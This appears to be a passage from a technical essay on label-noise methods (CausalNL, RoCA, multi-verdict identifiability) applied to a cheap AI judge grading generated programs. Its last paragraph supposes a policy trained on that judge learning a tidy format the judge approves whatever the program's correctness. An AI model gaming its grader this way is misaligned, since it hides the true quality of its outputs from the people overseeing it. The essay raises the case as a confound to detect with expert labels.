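Lin, Yao and Liu (2024) explain in *Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise* that noisy data alone reveal the transition matrix only for some "special" examples. For instance, if a program is certainly correct, its approval rate equals 1 − a(x). To extend this to other programs, researchers assume that similar examples have similar matrices, where "similar" may mean that they share a clean label or are close neighbours. These assumptions are hard to check with noisy labels. A judge that misreads long programs would violate the first assumption, because its error rate on short correct programs would be a poor estimate of its error rate on long ones.

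Collecting several verdicts on each output can replace some of these assumptions. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and others that two independent noisy labels per example are not enough to identify the matrix, but three informative ones are. The two pools of outputs below show why.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs | 50% | 80% |
| Good outputs approved | 90% | 75% |
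| Bad outputs approved | 30% | 0% |
| One verdict: approval | 60% | 60% |
| Two verdicts: both approve | 45% | 45% |
| Three verdicts: all approve | 37.8% | 33.75% |

Only the third verdict separates the pools. But the calculation requires independent errors, and a model that misreads an output once tends to misread it again. The calculation also requires a pool of good and bad outputs with the same error rates. If each output's quality is fixed, a thousand verdicts on a single output show only its approval rate, as in the previous table.

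Without any such assumption, the company can hardly do better than to train on the verdicts as they are. Zhu and colleagues proved that ignoring the noise gives a worst-case guarantee close to the best that any method can achieve from noisy labels alone. They measure how much a verdict reveals by its relative signal strength, which for two labels is

(P(approve | x) − ½) / (P(good | x) − ½), or zero if this is negative.

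An output that is certainly good has a strength of 0.4 if its approval rate is 70% and zero if it is 30%. The method achieved the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs with human labelling errors, by fitting a simple classifier to features that a network had learned from images without labels. Unlabelled data can therefore help against label noise without a model of the judge's errors.

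### How CausalNL uses the inputs

CausalNL, the method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the assumption that the clean label helps to produce the input. One of their examples is photographs of house numbers. The true number Y and other factors Z, such as lighting and font, produce the photograph X. Someone then reads the photograph and records the noisy label Ỹ. The joint distribution is

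P(X, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z) · P(Ỹ | Y, X).

The last factor is the transition matrix. The third factor describes how labels produce photographs, and the more we know about it, the fewer transition matrices fit the data.

To learn these factors, one neural network estimates Y from the photograph and another compresses everything else into a short list of numbers, Z. A third network reconstructs the photograph from Y and Z, and a fourth predicts the noisy label. Because Z is too short to describe the whole photograph, training favors values of Y that help reconstruct it. Y can take only as many values as there are labels, so it divides the photographs into groups.

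At this point Y is only a group number. CausalNL matches the groups to labels by training two copies of the system side by side. Each copy selects the examples whose noisy labels it predicts most easily, since those labels are more likely to be right, and the other copy learns from those examples.

CausalNL's lead over other methods was much larger when the noise was heavy. Yao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after making 20% to 50% of the training labels wrong, with errors that depended on the image. At 20%, CausalNL classified 81.5% of test images correctly, compared with 81.0% for the best of eight other methods. At 50%, the figures were 77.4% and 50.4%. They did not prove that the method recovers the right matrix, leaving that to future work.

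### Groups that have nothing to do with quality

Photographs of a 7 look alike, so knowing the digit helps a network reconstruct the photograph. Knowing that a program is incorrect helps much less in reconstructing its text, because a correct program and an incorrect one can differ by a single sign. If a network must divide programs into two groups to help reconstruct them, it will probably use topic, style or author.

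Suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs handle databases and 70% of these are correct, while the other 400 draw graphics and 40% of these are correct. The judge evaluates 80% of the programs in each group correctly, so it makes 200 mistakes. It approves 62% of the database programs and 44% of the graphics programs. A method that relied entirely on the groups would therefore label every database program correct and every graphics program incorrect. These labels would be wrong for 180 + 160 = 340 programs, 140 more than the judge got wrong. Using this method, we would also conclude that the judge was wrong about 404 programs, about twice the true number.

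CausalNL would not go this far, because it also learns from the verdicts it treats as reliable. But it assumes all labels are equally common, when the share of good outputs is one of the things the company wants to know.

Other methods start from different causal graphs. Lin and colleagues assume that hidden features cause both the image and the labelling errors. An annotator who mistakes one furry cat for a dog will probably mistake other furry cats for dogs, so images of furry cats should have similar transition matrices. Length or a confident tone could mislead an AI judge in the same way. In this graph, however, the clean label still influences the features that produce the input.

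Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, come closer to the causal view of correctness. They divide the input into a part that determines the clean label and a part that contributes to labelling errors. For a program, these might be the code and the comments. They prove that a version of the transition matrix is identifiable if a method can recover the misleading part. However, their training procedure treats the noisy labels it is most confident about as clean, so a judge's confident mistakes could remain in the corrected labels.

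A method can also avoid choosing a causal direction. *Partial Label Supervision for Agnostic Generative Noisy Label Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same training objective whether the label produces the input or the input produces the label. This makes the method easier to apply when the direction is unclear, but it doesn't identify the direction.

### Which corrections depend on the direction?

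*Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) compares two common strategies. Semi-supervised methods keep the labels that look reliable and treat the other examples as unlabelled. Noise-modelling methods estimate how clean labels turn into noisy ones. The researchers argue that semi-supervised methods do not help if the features cause the label, while the causal direction does not affect noise modelling.

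If they are right, a company that accepts the causal view of correctness should expect little from discarding doubtful verdicts and keeping the programs as unlabelled data. It could still gain from estimating which kinds of program the judge misjudges, but that would require an assumption about T(x), whatever the causal direction. The two strategies overlap in CausalNL, which models the noise but also depends on the label producing the input.

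The paper also presents a method for discovering the causal structure of a dataset with noisy labels. Two years later, a team with some of the same members published a test for the same purpose.

### Finding the direction by adding noise

The test, RoCA, comes from *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and relies on an asymmetry in the noisy labels. If the input causes the clean label, P(X) should carry no information about P(Ỹ | X), because the noisy label is also an effect of the input. P(X) should be informative if the clean label causes the input, as long as the noisy labels are somewhat related to the clean ones. RoCA therefore checks whether groups of inputs found without labels predict the noisy labels.

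1. Divide the inputs into as many groups as there are labels, using the inputs alone.
2. Assign one label to each group so that the groups disagree with the noisy labels as little as possible.
3. Replace some noisy labels with other labels at random, more often for inputs whose features have larger values. Do this at 20 average noise levels between 0 and 50%.
4. At each level, measure how often the group labels disagree with the altered labels, and fit a straight line to the results.
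5. Repeat the noise and the line-fitting 30 times. If the average slope differs significantly from zero, classify the dataset as anticausal, and otherwise as causal.

To see why the slope matters, suppose there are two labels. Let d(x) be the chance that the group label disagrees with the noisy label on input x, and let ρ(x) be the share of labels flipped there. The average disagreement then changes by the average of

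(1 − 2d(x)) · ρ(x).

If the groups do no better than a coin toss on every input, d(x) is ½ and the disagreement stays at 50% however many labels we flip. If they disagree with the noisy labels 20% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels raises the disagreement to 26%.

The flip rates vary because an average error rate can hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose the groups are always wrong in one half of the data and always right in the other. Flipping labels equally often everywhere would leave the disagreement at 50%. Flipping 40% of the labels in the first half and 20% in the second lowers it to 40%, which shows that the groups were not guessing.

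### How well the test works

The researchers tested RoCA on 22 datasets, made up of 19 tables of numbers or categories and three collections of images. They used ten versions of each table, one with its original labels and nine with added label errors. RoCA gave the right answer for 96.2% of the versions of the 13 anticausal tables, but for only 51.6% of the versions of the six causal ones, where its results varied widely. Among ten other methods, the highest scores were 78.3% on the anticausal tables and 40% on the causal ones.

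| Causal dataset | Correct answers from RoCA |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 100% |
| Chess positions, predicting whether White can win | 100% |
| DNA sequences, predicting the type of splice site | 50% |
| Parameters, predicting answers | 50% |
| Amino acids, predicting protein structure | 10% |
| Symptoms, predicting a disease classification | 0% |

Schölkopf and colleagues use gene splicing as an example of causal prediction, but RoCA classified the splicing data as anticausal when the labels had no added errors. On the real datasets, RoCA was right about 96% of the time when the data were anticausal and 42% of the time when they were causal. If half of all datasets were causal, an "anticausal" result would therefore be right about 62% of the time, and a "causal" result about 91%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because only five of the real datasets were causal.

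The zero for the disease data may not be a failure. Yao and colleagues suggest that a common cause affects both the symptoms and the label. A simpler possibility is that the label is ambiguous. Symptoms lead to a doctor's diagnosis, but the disease causes the symptoms, so the dataset is causal if the label means the diagnosis and anticausal if it means the disease. The same ambiguity arises when a label for an AI output could mean either the judge's verdict or the output's quality.

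RoCA classified all the image datasets as anticausal. One of them, Clothing1M, contains a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, and the paper itself describes it as causal because the image determines the class. The image results therefore can't show whether RoCA would correctly classify a causal image dataset.

A more basic problem is that the proof of a zero slope for causal data assumes the groups are random guesses of the clean label on every input. Independence of cause and mechanism does not guarantee this. Suppose answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words and the standard accepts answers of up to 700 words. Length causes the label, and the distribution of lengths contains no information about the limit. A method that makes two groups will probably split the answers at 500 words. Once the groups are matched to labels, they disagree with the clean labels only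 between 500 and 700 words, which is 20% of answers. With equal flip rates, the slope is 0.6, so RoCA would classify the data as anticausal.

Groups unrelated to the labels can also produce a slope by chance, because step 2 always picks the better match. With 120 examples, as in the disease dataset, and two equally common labels, such groups would disagree with the labels about 46% of the time on average, not 50%, which gives a slope of about 0.07. Repeating the flips 30 times on the same examples measures the slope more precisely, but can't show whether it arose by chance.

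### Direction in text

None of the 22 datasets consists of text. Jin and colleagues compared description lengths for translated sentences, but not for texts and their labels. Researchers more often settle the direction of a text label by argument. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats predicting the helpfulness of book reviews as causal, because a review's quality influences how helpful readers find it. It also treats predicting a news article's topic as causal, because the content determines the category. But it treats predicting a film's genre from a plot description as anticausal, because the genre shapes the description. Topic and genre are similar labels, and one could reasonably argue for either direction with both. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that researchers often combine datasets without regard to their causal direction, so a test on the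 combined data might not have a single right answer.

### Running the test on judged outputs

The company could apply RoCA to 1,000 programs written for one prompt. A text-embedding model would turn each program into a list of numbers, and a clustering method would divide the lists into two groups. The company would match the groups to the cheap judge's verdicts, flip some of the verdicts and measure the slope.

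Scores from 1 to 5 would also be a problem for RoCA, which assumes that a labeller who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. A judge who misjudges a 4 is more likely to give it a 3 or a 5 than a 1. Yao and colleagues recommend first estimating the clean labels with another method, but that would be little use to a company that wants to know the causal direction to choose such a method.

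A slope near zero would suggest that these groups can't help predict the verdicts, although a different way of grouping the programs might. A clear slope could have several explanations besides quality producing the outputs.

If the company pooled outputs from many prompts, the groups might correspond to kinds of prompt. Suppose half the programs answer easy prompts and half answer hard ones, and the judge approves 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. Groups that matched the two kinds of prompt would disagree with 30% of the verdicts, giving a slope of 0.4 with equal flip rates, even if they were unrelated to which answers to a given prompt were better. To check for this, the company could shuffle the verdicts among the answers to each prompt and rerun the test. Any slope that remained would come from the prompts or from chance.

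A common cause could produce a slope within a single prompt, as the unrecorded policy versions that differed in comment style and accuracy would. RoCA isn't designed to separate this case from an anticausal one. It assumes there are no hidden common causes, yet the researchers say that in four of their "anticausal" datasets, a third variable affects both the features and the label. An "anticausal" result would therefore fit both the intention view and the knowledge view.

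Training the policy on the same judge could also create groups that match the verdicts. Suppose the judge approves 95% of programs in a tidy format and 30% of the others, regardless of quality. After training, the policy uses the tidy format 90% of the time. Groups based on format would disagree with only 7.5% of the verdicts, giving a slope of 0.85. If half the programs in each format were correct, the groups would carry no information about correctness. The company could detect this by having experts label a few hundred of the same programs and repeating the calculation with their labels. The slope would then be close to zero.
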